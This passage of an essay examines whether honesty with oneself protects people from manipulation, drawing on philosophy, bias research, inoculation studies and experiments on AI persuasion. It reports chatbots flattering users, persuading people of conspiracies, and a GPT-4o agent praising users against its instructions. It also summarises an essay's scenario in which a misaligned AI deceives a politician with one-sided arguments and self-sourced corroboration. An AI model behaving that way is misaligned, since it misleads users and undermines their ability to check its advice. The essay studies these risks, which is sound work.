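Torres and Brooks, both real users, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite other research in which some people recognised flattery and became sceptical, while others accepted it, including one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". That person's response comes closer to self-deception than anything in the simulations, because they noticed a reason for doubt and explained it away.

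General distrust of AI doesn't protect people much either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the AI less and thought its advice was worse, but its flattery affected them just as much. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. If that pattern is causal, people may be misled because they believe the adviser is neutral rather than because they believe they can't be fooled.

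### Can you cheat an honest man?

According to an old saying, you can't cheat an honest man. The saying fits confidence tricks in which the swindler offers the victim a share in a crooked deal, such as a fixed race. The victim has to be willing to cheat someone else, which makes it hard for him to complain to the police afterwards.

The saying is false as a general rule about fraud. A caller who pretends to be from a bank relies on the customer's wish to protect her savings, and a fake charity relies on generosity. Someone who sends money to a voice that sounds like her grandson's is acting reasonably on false information, without a dishonest motive and perhaps without any comforting illusion.

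The saying is also about honesty towards other people, while the defence considered here is honesty with oneself. An accountant who never cheats a client may still deceive himself about how well his own investments are doing, and a swindler may be clear about his own motives. The saying could therefore be true of one kind of honesty but not the other.

A narrower and more plausible claim is that people who are honest with themselves are harder to cheat when the bait is something they want to believe. Interviewing victims would be a poor way to test this. Anyone who has lost money to a fake investment can look back and find warnings they ignored, but people whose investments turned out well may have ignored similar ones. A fair test would have to measure how honest people were with themselves before anyone tried to defraud them, then compare those who paid with those who refused the same offer.

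Such a test would still leave out the many cases in which the victim didn't want to believe the false answer. For example, Claude misled the quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study, even though they could only lose money by believing a falsehood.

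## Why is honesty with oneself proposed as a defence, and is the argument sound?

A manipulator often exploits a fear the target hasn't noticed, a wish she won't admit, or her confidence that nobody can fool her. That is why people propose honesty with oneself as a defence, and a modest form of the argument is sound. Admitting a wish gives her a reason to look harder at the answer she hoped for, and admitting that others can fool her gives her a reason to check what they say. But neither helps much against convincing false evidence she can't check, and few people can discover their motives through introspection alone.

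### From Kant to Harari

The philosopher Immanuel Kant condemned what he called the inner lie in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). One of his examples is a man who flatters himself that he reveres God's law when he only fears punishment. Kant thought inner lies were easy to find but hard to explain, because a lie seems to need a second person to deceive.

Kant argued that people who deceive themselves throw away their own dignity. He set aside the harm they do to themselves, since objecting on that ground would make lying merely imprudent. He also called self-deception a "rotten spot" from which untruthfulness spreads into a person's dealings with others. On this view, people who lie to themselves go on to mislead others, but Kant did not say that they become easy to mislead.

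Grenberg (2015), in *Self-deception and self-knowledge*, illustrates Kant's point with Jane Austen's *Emma*, an example that comes closer to the idea of a defence. Emma is comfortable at home and afraid of losing that comfort, so she persuades herself that she never wants to marry. She also thinks she is a gifted matchmaker. When Mr Elton writes a riddle praising a woman's "soft eye" and "ready wit", he means Emma, but she is sure he means her friend Harriet. She raises Harriet's hopes, and Harriet suffers when the truth comes out. Mr Elton did not intend the riddle to mislead Emma, but someone who wanted to mislead her could have used the same wishes.

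The English mathematician William K. Clifford connected self-deception with other people's lies in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of paying for an overhaul and sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails, but it sinks. Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths because he reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them, and says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

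Clifford then argues that such habits make the believer's neighbours "ready to deceive". If a man believes things because they are comforting, his friends learn that he doesn't much care about the truth, and they start telling him comforting things. Something similar happens when developers train chatbots on user ratings, because users who reward pleasant answers get more of them. The Spectator objected in January 1877 to some of the examples that Clifford used to show the wickedness of credulity. The shipowner is an odd example of credulity, since nobody lied to him.

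In a September 2018 essay for The Guardian, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that people have a will but not a free one, because they cannot choose what they desire. He warned that if companies and governments learn to use machines to manipulate those desires, people who believe in free will may be the easiest targets. In his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, published the same year, he wrote that the old advice to "know thyself" had never been more urgent, because companies and governments now compete to "hack" people. He observes his own mind through meditation.

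On this argument, a person has to understand herself at least as well as the algorithm does. So far, chatbots have not needed to understand people better than they understand themselves in order to persuade them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points to their persuasive effect. Those were single conversations, though, and a system that chooses what someone sees for years might make more use of what it learns about her.

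### Three versions of the argument

None of these sources contains a complete argument that honesty with oneself protects people from manipulation, so the versions below are reconstructions. They are easy to confuse with one another, but they fail at different steps.

One is about knowing what moves you, and it is the closest to Harari:

- Manipulators get around people's judgement by setting off fears, habits and desires.
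- Someone who knows which of these move her can notice when a message sets one off.
- Once she notices, she can stop and judge the message on its merits.
- Therefore, knowing what moves her makes her harder to manipulate.

A shopper who knows that countdowns make her panic might close the page when Ellie mentions that the discount ends in ten minutes.

Another is about admitting what you want to be true:

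- People accept weaker proof of claims they want to be true.
- A manipulator who guesses what someone wants can therefore convince her with weak proof.
- If she admits the wish, she can demand as much proof as she would for an unwelcome claim.
- Therefore, admitting the wish makes her harder to mislead about that subject.

The remaining version is about admitting that others can fool you:

- Some false claims look sound even to a careful person, and only a check against something outside the conversation will expose them.
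- People who think nobody can fool them see no need for such checks.
- People who admit that others can fool them do see the need, and they check.
- Therefore, they catch more false claims.

Each version depends on people acting on what they admit, which they often fail to do. The sponsored labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop roughly doubled how well people detected the promotion but made no significant difference to what they chose. A person could likewise admit to herself that she wants a chatbot's answer to be true and still believe it.

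### When the evidence itself is false

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can raise the rent. The chatbot cites a made-up court ruling that allows the increase, with a plausible name, date and case number. She had hoped for the opposite answer and knows that she had, but she believes the chatbot, without deceiving herself, because real rulings usually look like that.

Admitting one's wishes can prevent only the deceptions that depend on those wishes. If 40 per cent of the false beliefs that a chatbot gave people depended on a wish, and admitting the wish prevented half of those, the total would fall by 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but cases like the tenant's limit how much this version can achieve.

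A defender can reply that honesty with oneself is meant only to make people harder to fool. The version of the argument about fallibility also applies to the tenant, since she could look up the ruling even without a particular reason to doubt it. This is a good reply, but it gives self-knowledge a smaller role. A law firm could require its staff to look up every ruling that a chatbot cites, which would protect a vain lawyer as well as a humble one. Honesty with oneself matters more where nobody imposes such a rule, because people then have to see for themselves that they need one.

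Self-deception can even protect people by accident. A man who wrongly thinks he is an expert on headphones may ignore everything Ellie tells him and keep his commission-free pair. He will ignore good advice too, so vanity is not a defence to recommend. But a person who becomes more honest about his ignorance may become more willing to listen to a manipulator, unless he also learns to check what he is told.

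### Can people know what moves them?

Kant wrote that self-knowledge is the first of all duties to oneself, and that it requires a "descent into the hell of self-cognition". *The Duty of Self-Knowledge* (Ware, 2009) explains that he also thought people can never be certain of their own motives, partly because they like to credit themselves with nobler ones than they have. Kant suggested that they infer their character from their conduct instead, but the same bias can affect how they interpret that conduct.

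Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about much simpler things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

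This is a serious problem for the advice to know what moves you. A shopper who asks herself why she likes the sponsored headphones may sincerely answer "the sound quality" when she likes them because Ellie described them first. It is less of a problem for the advice to admit what you want. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the causes of their judgments, but accepted that people know a good deal about what they are thinking and feeling. The doctoral student can know that she wants to finish her dissertation this year without knowing how far the wish has distorted her forecast.

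She can then use what she knows without measuring the distortion. If a chatbot praises her plan in three sentences, she can ask whether three sentences of criticism would have convinced her that the plan was bad. If not, she should need more than three sentences of praise to conclude that it is good. She can make this comparison without noticing how the wish affects her judgment, though she could still give herself a dishonest answer.

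She could also overcorrect. Four welcome signals that each double her odds and four unwelcome ones that each halve them should leave her where she started, at 50 per cent. If she halves the weight of all the good news because she distrusts her own hopes, the sum on the log-odds scale is

(4 × ½) − (4 × 1) = −2

Her odds fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. If she admits a wish, she learns which way she might be biased, but not how large the bias is or whether she is biased in this case.

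Looking inward can also give false reassurance. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rate themselves as less prone than others to a range of biases. Pronin and Matthew Kugler later traced this partly to introspection, because people search their own thoughts for signs of bias but judge others by their behaviour. If a bias leaves no trace in conscious thought, a person who looks for it will find nothing whether or not she has it, so finding nothing is no evidence either way.

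Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012) that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. This second finding is strong evidence against the idea that admitting one's fallibility improves judgement by itself. It is weaker evidence against the version of the argument that relies on checking, because the participants had nothing to consult beyond the reasoning problems they were given.

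Pronin and Kugler found that people stopped claiming to be less biased than others after learning how much of their thinking happens outside awareness. This is somewhat encouraging because the argument about fallibility requires that admission, and people made it after learning a general fact about minds, without having to uncover their own hidden motives.

Making the admission last may be harder. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a prevailing view among researchers that people can become humbler about one topic for a while, but that their general sense of their own fallibility is hard to change. The paper challenges that view using reflective dialogue led by an AI. Other uses of AI may make people less humble. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are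 less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Admitting what one doesn't know is part of honesty with oneself, so advice from a chatbot may weaken the habit that is supposed to protect people from AI deception.

### Does the advice blame the victim?

Telling people to be honest with themselves can sound like blaming victims for being deceived. Clifford invites this objection when he writes that a man who pushes away doubts about a belief he learned as a child, and avoids books and people that question it, leads a life that is "one long sin against mankind". He also says that someone too busy to study the evidence "should have no time to believe". That is an inadequate answer for a person caring for a sick parent at midnight, with a chatbot and no doctor to ask.

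Clifford softens this elsewhere. He considers "simple souls" whose teachers raised them to fear doubt, and asks who led them astray, which moves at least some of the blame to the teachers. He also accepts that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief. The carer could therefore follow the chatbot's suggestion as the best available guess and still call the doctor in the morning.

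The usual reply to the objection is that advice and blame are separate. Advising someone to lock her door does not excuse the burglar, and the retailer that hid its commission remains responsible for misleading the shopper, however carelessly she chose. This reply works for advice given beforehand, but less well afterwards, when "you wanted to believe it" is easy to say about almost any victim and hard to disprove. A victim who believes this may also be too ashamed to report what happened, which leaves the manipulator free to carry on.

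The three versions differ in whether they blame the victim. Saying that she ignored her own wishes faults her in particular, unlike saying that anyone can be fooled. The objection is strongest when the advice replaces action by those who control the machine. If the retailer published tips on self-awareness but kept the commission secret, it would be asking shoppers to protect themselves when it could simply tell them about the commission.

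### If a machine could convince anyone of anything

A thought experiment from an online debate about self-deception imagines an extreme case of human fallibility. A machine far cleverer than any person writes a library of books for one reader. Each book argues for a different religion or for atheism, and each will probably convince him, even though he knows what the machine is doing. He rolls dice to choose a book, reads the one on Zoroastrianism and becomes a Zoroastrian. A sceptical friend points out that he would have been just as sure of any other religion if the dice had landed differently.

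The friend's argument applies the likelihood ratio. If the book would convince the reader 99 per cent of the time whether or not Zoroastrianism is true, the ratio is 1, and being convinced is no evidence that it is true. He should be as confident in Zoroastrianism as he was before he opened the book.

The reader can answer that he began with strong doubts and that the evidence was good enough to overcome them. This would be reasonable if he had been right to expect a weaker book. But suppose he underestimated the machine and thought it could convince him of a false religion only 5 per cent of the time. He would then calculate a ratio of about 20 and become far too confident, even though he had not lied to himself.

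He also points out that textbooks on Gödel's theorem, a famous result in mathematical logic, set out to convince their readers, and the theorem is true. But a reader with enough training can check each step of a proof, and a proof of a false theorem would contain a step that fails. Having checked every step can therefore be strong evidence even when finding an argument convincing is not evidence at all. Readers cannot check most arguments about religion, politics or headphones this completely. Even if every fact in them is true, the author may have left out facts that support the other side.

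People may also be unable to follow the rule while they read, because a machine that can convince anyone could presumably convince them that its argument is an exception. Anyone who wants to use the rule would therefore have to commit to it in advance, for example by deciding not to change a major belief because of a single conversation.

No current system is this persuasive. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, AI's advantage was several points on a 100-point scale, though Clark (2026) summed them up in *Import AI 462* by writing that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans". In the experiment that compared right and wrong advice from people and from GPT-5, human advisers were about twice as likely to persuade when they were right as when they were wrong (65/33), while GPT-5 was only about 1.2 times as likely (78/63). If an adviser is equally likely to be right or wrong, someone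 who has been persuaded should therefore be 66 per cent confident in a human's answer and only 55 per cent confident in GPT-5's.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explains why this ratio matters to society. As its title indicates, models can persuade people of conspiracy theories as well as true claims. If people could sense when a model was inventing or selecting its evidence, true claims would have an advantage, and persuasive AI might help people agree on the facts.

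Ignoring every persuasive AI would still be a mistake. In *Just the Facts*, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and people who refused to listen would have missed the correction. The effect was clearly weaker only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief cut its replies from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 without a clear loss of effect. The participants seem to have responded largely to evidence, as they should.

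How much someone loses by refusing to listen depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose she asks an irresistible AI 100 yes-or-no questions she knows nothing about, and it argues for the true answer 95 times. She gets 95 right if she believes it every time, and about 50 if she ignores it and guesses. Compared with guessing, believing the AI gains her 47.5 right answers on average and loses her 2.5. Ignoring it makes sense only if each answer she would lose by believing it matters more than 19 times as much as each one she would gain. That could happen if the AI were honest about small things and lied about important ones.

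The AI in this example would have convinced her of either answer, so she can't use the quality of its arguments to judge which one is true. Its choice of side is strong evidence, though, because it chooses the true side 19 times as often as the false one. She therefore needs to know why it argues for one answer rather than the other. The reason was a roll of the dice for the library of religions, and it is often the commission for Ellie.

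*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if such systems were common but not reliably truthful, people would have less justification for any belief they had formed through argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a belief but not a reason to think the belief is false. The paper also warns that such systems could intensify motivated reasoning. For instance, they could give people an excuse to dismiss any argument they disliked as machine persuasion, while accepting equally slick arguments that they liked. Someone who was honest about her wishes would have to apply the same suspicion to both kinds of argument.

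### The pressure to trust a useful machine

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that if AI systems become the best advisers available, it will usually be in people's interest to believe them. Catching a rare lie will then depend on someone noticing that something is off and caring enough about the truth to look into it. The essay therefore rejects the library's picture of manipulation as a contest between a persuader and a wary reader.

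The essay describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI has a long record of good advice. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report criticises his record, and constituents write in to complain, but all of this corroboration traces back, directly or indirectly, to the same AI. When she asks for the case in his defence, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

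Suppose she puts the chance that he is undermining her at 5 per cent, then hears the accusation from six sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the sources are independent, the combined ratio is 2⁶, or 64, and she should be about 77 per cent sure. If all six repeat one claim by the AI, the ratio is still only 2, and she should be about 10 per cent sure. Even if she weighs each source honestly, she could wrongly end up 77 per cent sure in the second case by counting one source six times.

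The essay lists what leads people to believe a claim, including the source's record, the views of colleagues and authorities, repetition, self-interest and comfort. It argues that an AI could exploit most of these. A person's own habit of seeking the truth is the hardest to exploit, but the essay predicts that most officials won't make the effort, because checking takes time and those who distrust a very capable adviser may lose out to rivals who trust it.

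In the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, the author added that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since much of its influence would come from the trust it had earned by being useful. This matters for the defence because the AI would lie in the same tone it used for good advice, so someone on guard against flattery and pressure would have nothing to notice.

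The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the AI's goal is to deceive, that different AI systems may cooperate to do so, and that there are no safeguards. The essay does not predict that AI will convince people of absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3. But the pressure it describes can arise without a malicious AI, because anyone who relies on a tool that is nearly always right will be tempted to stop checking it.

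Clifford's shipowner was in much the same position. His ship had come home safely from many voyages, an overhaul would have been expensive, and he took the ship's record as proof that it was seaworthy, though the record could not show that. He mainly needed to admit a plain fact about his conduct, that he had not inspected the ship, rather than a hidden desire. The politician can similarly ask herself whether she believes the accusation because she has investigated it or because investigating would be slow and awkward. This takes much less introspection than working out her deepest motives.

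She cannot investigate everything. If a check takes an hour and always catches an error, and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only when an error would set her back more than 1,000 hours of work. She can therefore skip it for most of her correspondence, but not before dismissing a trusted colleague. Even then, she needs evidence that the AI has not shaped, such as the adviser's own account or his original papers. Without such evidence, being honest with herself can at most stop her from claiming to know that he is guilty.

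## Does self-examination protect people when it is tested?

In a few experiments, self-examination has helped people recognise manipulation, but there is little evidence that it stops manipulation from working. Women who had just learned how extraverted they were became much better at picking out ads written for their personality type. Students who discovered that a fake expert had fooled them became harder for other fake experts to persuade. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, and nobody appears to have published a test of self-examination against a manipulative one.

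Most of the research measured whether people noticed manipulation, not whether they resisted it. People who notice manipulation can still be swayed by it, as Salvi and colleagues found with the labels in their bookshop.

### Recognising ads aimed at oneself

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers et al., 2021) tested whether thinking about their own personality helps people spot ads that target it. It used ten beauty ads from an earlier study. Five were for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five were for introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". British women aged 18 to 40 said whether each ad was aimed at someone with their personality. An extravert was right if she said yes to the extravert ads and no to the others.

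In the first experiment, 284 women completed a questionnaire, read a short description of the trait it measured and saw how they compared with 100 other people. The trait was extraversion for half of them and, for the rest, how readily they take to technology, a trait unrelated to the ads. The second experiment, with 544 women, left out the personal score and, for some, the questionnaire as well.

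| What the women did before judging the ads | Ads judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Extraversion: description, questionnaire and personal score | 90% |
| Technology: description, questionnaire and personal score | 64% |
| Extraversion: description and questionnaire | 83% |
| Extraversion: description only | 72% |
| Technology: description only | 70% |
| Technology: description and questionnaire | 67% |

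The largest gain in accuracy, 26 percentage points, required the personal score. Without the score, the extraversion questionnaire improved accuracy by 10 points over reading a description of extraversion and by 15 over the technology questionnaire. Answering questions about their own extraversion helped people, but reading about it made no clear difference, which supports the idea that people notice more when they know what influences them.

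The women had to think about the trait the ad targeted, though, and someone examining herself at home doesn't know which trait an advertiser has chosen. Moderately extraverted women also showed no benefit from the questionnaire alone, so they seem to have needed someone to tell them their score.

The score may have helped simply by telling women which type they were. Suppose a woman sorts a share *s* of the ads correctly into the two types, and there is a chance *k* that she puts herself in the same type as the questionnaire does. On average,

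accuracy = s × k + (1 − s) × (1 − k)

If *s* is 95 per cent and *k* is 65 per cent, her accuracy is about 64 per cent. If seeing her score raises *k* to 95 per cent, her accuracy rises to about 90 per cent, even though she is no better at reading ads. She gained this self-knowledge from a scoring table rather than by looking inward.

The labels seem to have fitted the women. In a supplementary analysis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues identified 73 women in the comparison groups who counted as introverts relative to a much larger population but would have counted as extraverts relative to the other participants. When the team rescored their answers as if they were extraverts, accuracy fell for 54 of them, which suggests that most of these women saw themselves as introverts too.

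Both experiments measured only whether people could detect targeted ads. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues left for future research whether women who recognised a targeted ad found it less appealing. Some people may like an ad more because it suits them. The women also knew that some of the ads targeted their personality type, and they could study each ad for as long as they liked. People talking to a chatbot get no such notice, and it can change its approach after every reply. A chatbot may also not need to exploit anyone's personality, since tailoring arguments to the individual made them little more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

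### Finding out that one has been fooled

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues studied a different kind of self-knowledge in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish ads with real experts speaking about their own field from ads with fake experts, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. After the lesson, ads with fake experts persuaded students less and ads with real ones persuaded them more. In a second experiment, the lesson's effect extended to new ads, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

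The third experiment compared two ways of convincing students that they needed the lesson. Some students just read that ads like these could fool them. Others rated how convincing an ad was, then learned that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, a fake stockbroker had fooled them. Only this demonstration made students clearly more resistant to fake experts. Students who were merely told about the danger may have assumed it applied to other people, as the bias blind spot would predict.

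Students in these experiments rated how manipulative the ads were and how much the ads persuaded them, so the experiments measured both detection and resistance. They are the best evidence that admitting one's own fallibility can protect people. But the students also learned how to tell a real expert from a fake one, so admitting their fallibility may have worked by giving them a reason to use that lesson. Someone who learns that a chatbot has fooled her but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones may gain much less.

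The third experiment does not seem to have been directly replicated. The idea behind it, that people think they are less vulnerable than others, has had mixed support. A 2020 attempt to repeat a 1986 study of this illusion succeeded only in part, according to *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

People may not need a new embarrassment to become more resistant to influence. *Comparing the impact of explicit and implicit resistance induction strategies*, a summary of a 2014 study by the security company CybSafe, reports that reminding people of a time when someone tried to influence them increased resistance as much as an explicit warning did, with less mental effort.

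Similarly, the students who argued with GPT-4.5 resisted it better once they knew that its earlier answers had been wrong. However, they may have learned that this chatbot was unreliable rather than that they were easy to fool.

### Habits of mind

Self-examination may matter more as a habit than as an exercise before a test. Psychologists have studied three habits that resemble honesty with oneself. Cognitive reflection is checking the first answer that comes to mind, actively open-minded thinking is looking for evidence against one's beliefs, and intellectual humility is recognising that one may be wrong.

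People with these habits tend to be better at recognising false news. In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. This counts against the worry that clever people mainly use their reasoning to defend what they want to believe. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that favouring one's own side, roughly the opposite of actively open-minded thinking, was more closely linked to believing misinformation than low cognitive reflection was. Shauna Bowes and Arber Tasimi, also in 2022, linked intellectual humility to less belief in fake news and conspiracy theories.

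These are correlations, and people who reflect more may also be better educated or follow the news more closely. They also concern detection, because participants judged headlines that nobody was pressing them to accept. The evidence about AI arguments is inconsistent. Cognitive reflection was associated with resistance to deceptive arguments in Yeo and colleagues' experiment but gave no clear protection in Danry's.

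Some experimental evidence suggests that stopping to think helps. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook had people judge headlines in a hurry while holding a pattern in memory, then judge them again without a time limit. The second look reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. The researchers made people take that second look, though, so the experiment can't show whether training would lead them to take one on their own. The AI-led dialogues about intellectual humility have a similar limitation, because making people humbler doesn't necessarily make them harder to mislead.

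*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people noticed and resisted a chatbot's tactics in live conversation. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in things they had not asked for. People who were less susceptible to misinformation flagged more of these tactics, but the correlation was weak (0.19, accounting for less than 4 per cent of the differences between people), and they were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Participants flagged flattery only 4 per cent of the time, yet they followed the recommendations that came with it 77 per cent of the time.

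### Learning the tricks in advance

Inoculation teaches people about manipulation before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. People see a weakened argument against something they believe, along with a rebuttal, which prepares them for stronger attacks. McGuire's early experiments measured resistance by checking whether people kept beliefs they had never had to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth. FORRT's *The relative efficacy of various types of prior belief-defense* lists a successful replication from 2024.

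Newer versions teach people to recognize manipulation techniques instead of rebutting particular arguments. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique and gives a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The videos mainly teach viewers about manipulators, but someone who learns that manipulators exploit outrage also has a reason to notice her own outrage.

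In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that inoculation games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of everything. A reader who only becomes more suspicious will catch more false stories, but she will also reject more true ones. Suppose she calls 70 per cent of false stories false, along with 30 per cent of true ones. A false story is then 2.3 times as likely as a true one to be called false. If a course leads her to reject 80 per cent of false stories but also 42 per cent of true ones, this likelihood ratio drops to 1.9, so her verdict is weaker evidence that a story is false. If she rejects 80 per cent of false stories and still only 30 per cent of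 true ones, the ratio rises to 2.7.

According to two earlier analyses, inoculation mostly produced suspicion. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes the meta-analysis as a reply from inoculation's proponents, based on 33 of their own experiments. The larger dataset counts in their favour, but an independent test would be more convincing.

People can also recognise a manipulation technique without knowing whether the claim is true. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues reported five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false stories. On its own, a video on emotional language helped people recognise emotional manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones. This makes sense because both true and false headlines can be frightening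 or calm.

People did improve when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether what they read is accurate. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers' explanation is that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. The combination worked by increasing belief in true headlines, not by making people better at catching lies.

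An accuracy prompt is close to honesty with oneself, since it leads people to ask whether they have grounds for what they believe. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants in total, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share. Willingness to share is closer to behaviour than a rating of whether the news is true, but the result doesn't show that the prompts made anyone harder to persuade.

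The skills may not carry over to everyday browsing. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 3,832 people. The researchers showed some participants the emotional-language video as they scrolled through a simulated feed, and recorded what people read, liked and shared without asking them to look for manipulation. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts designed to test that one technique. It had no reliable effect with real posts, or with invented ones that also used other techniques.

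Inoculation also fades, and researchers have tried to prolong it with reminders. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments that followed 11,759 people over time. In the video experiments from the original paper, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, the main measure was how manipulative people found a series of posts. This measures detection, although the title refers to "resistance".

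In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on false claims written by AI. They taught people 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a persuasive claim can still be true. The experiment's 749 participants each rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. The lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and close to zero for familiar ones. People rarely seemed to use what they had learned. They mentioned a strategy from the lesson in only 4.1 per cent of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent among people who had no lesson.

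### Preparing for a live chatbot

Lessons given before people talk with a chatbot have had mixed results. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, telling people beforehand about the chatbot's tactics did not significantly reduce how often they followed its recommendations. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need first-hand experience of AI failures, not just facts about them.

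Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more active lesson on 274 Americans. For about 15 minutes, some of them played a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause or promoted certain hotels.

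The lesson reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, so a chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people would persuade about 37 per cent. The result was only just statistically significant, and participants knew that no real money would change hands. The lesson also reduced persuasion in the charity and hotel conversations, so it may have made people generally harder to persuade rather than better at judging whom to believe.

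Participants in that experiment learned about the AI rather than themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning, also about AI, that roughly halved attitude change. Self-examination would be worth recommending as a separate defence only if it added to the protection that such lessons and warnings give.

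### The missing experiment

A direct test would need people who want a particular answer to be true. Researchers could create this preference by randomly giving each participant either a ticket that pays £5 if the answer to a difficult question is "yes" or one that pays £5 if it is "no". Participants would also earn money for answering correctly, so they would earn less if they wrongly believed the answer they wanted.

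Before talking to a chatbot, one group would write down which answer they hoped for, how sure they were and what would change their minds. A second group would write for equally long about something unrelated, and a third would read a warning about chatbots. The chatbot would then argue for the right or the wrong answer, again chosen at random, so its advice would sometimes be welcome and sometimes not. Participants' final answers would be used to measure resistance, and they would also be asked whether and how the chatbot had tried to mislead them, to measure detection.

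If admitting a wish protects people, the writing exercise should make them less likely to accept false advice, mainly when the advice is welcome, but not much less likely to accept true advice. If they reject both kinds equally often, the exercise has only made them more suspicious. If the warning works just as well, there is no need to ask people about their wishes.

The experiment would have to be large. If 60 per cent of people normally accept the false advice, researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent, and over 1,500 per group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 55 per cent. They should also retest the same people a few weeks later without repeating the exercise, because a defence that works only right after a reminder would be little use in everyday life.

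The exercise would be safer on paper than led by a chatbot. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation with a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent was instructed to challenge people and not to flatter them, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. People who used it ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than people who followed the same programme as a written survey. Their doubts may have been reasonable, but the agent's praise could also have distorted their self-examination.

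## What else protects people from manipulation by AI?

In two experiments, software that pointed out manipulation during a conversation made people less likely to go along with it, but one of the two programs could read the manipulator's plans, which a real product could not do. Warnings and labels attached to ads, products and messages have worked less well. Detectors that have only the text often miss a company's goal behind a reply when the chatbot has instructions to hide it. In the European Union, chatbots now have to tell people that they are machines, though a shopper wouldn't learn about a commission from that.

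### Pop-ups on targeted ads

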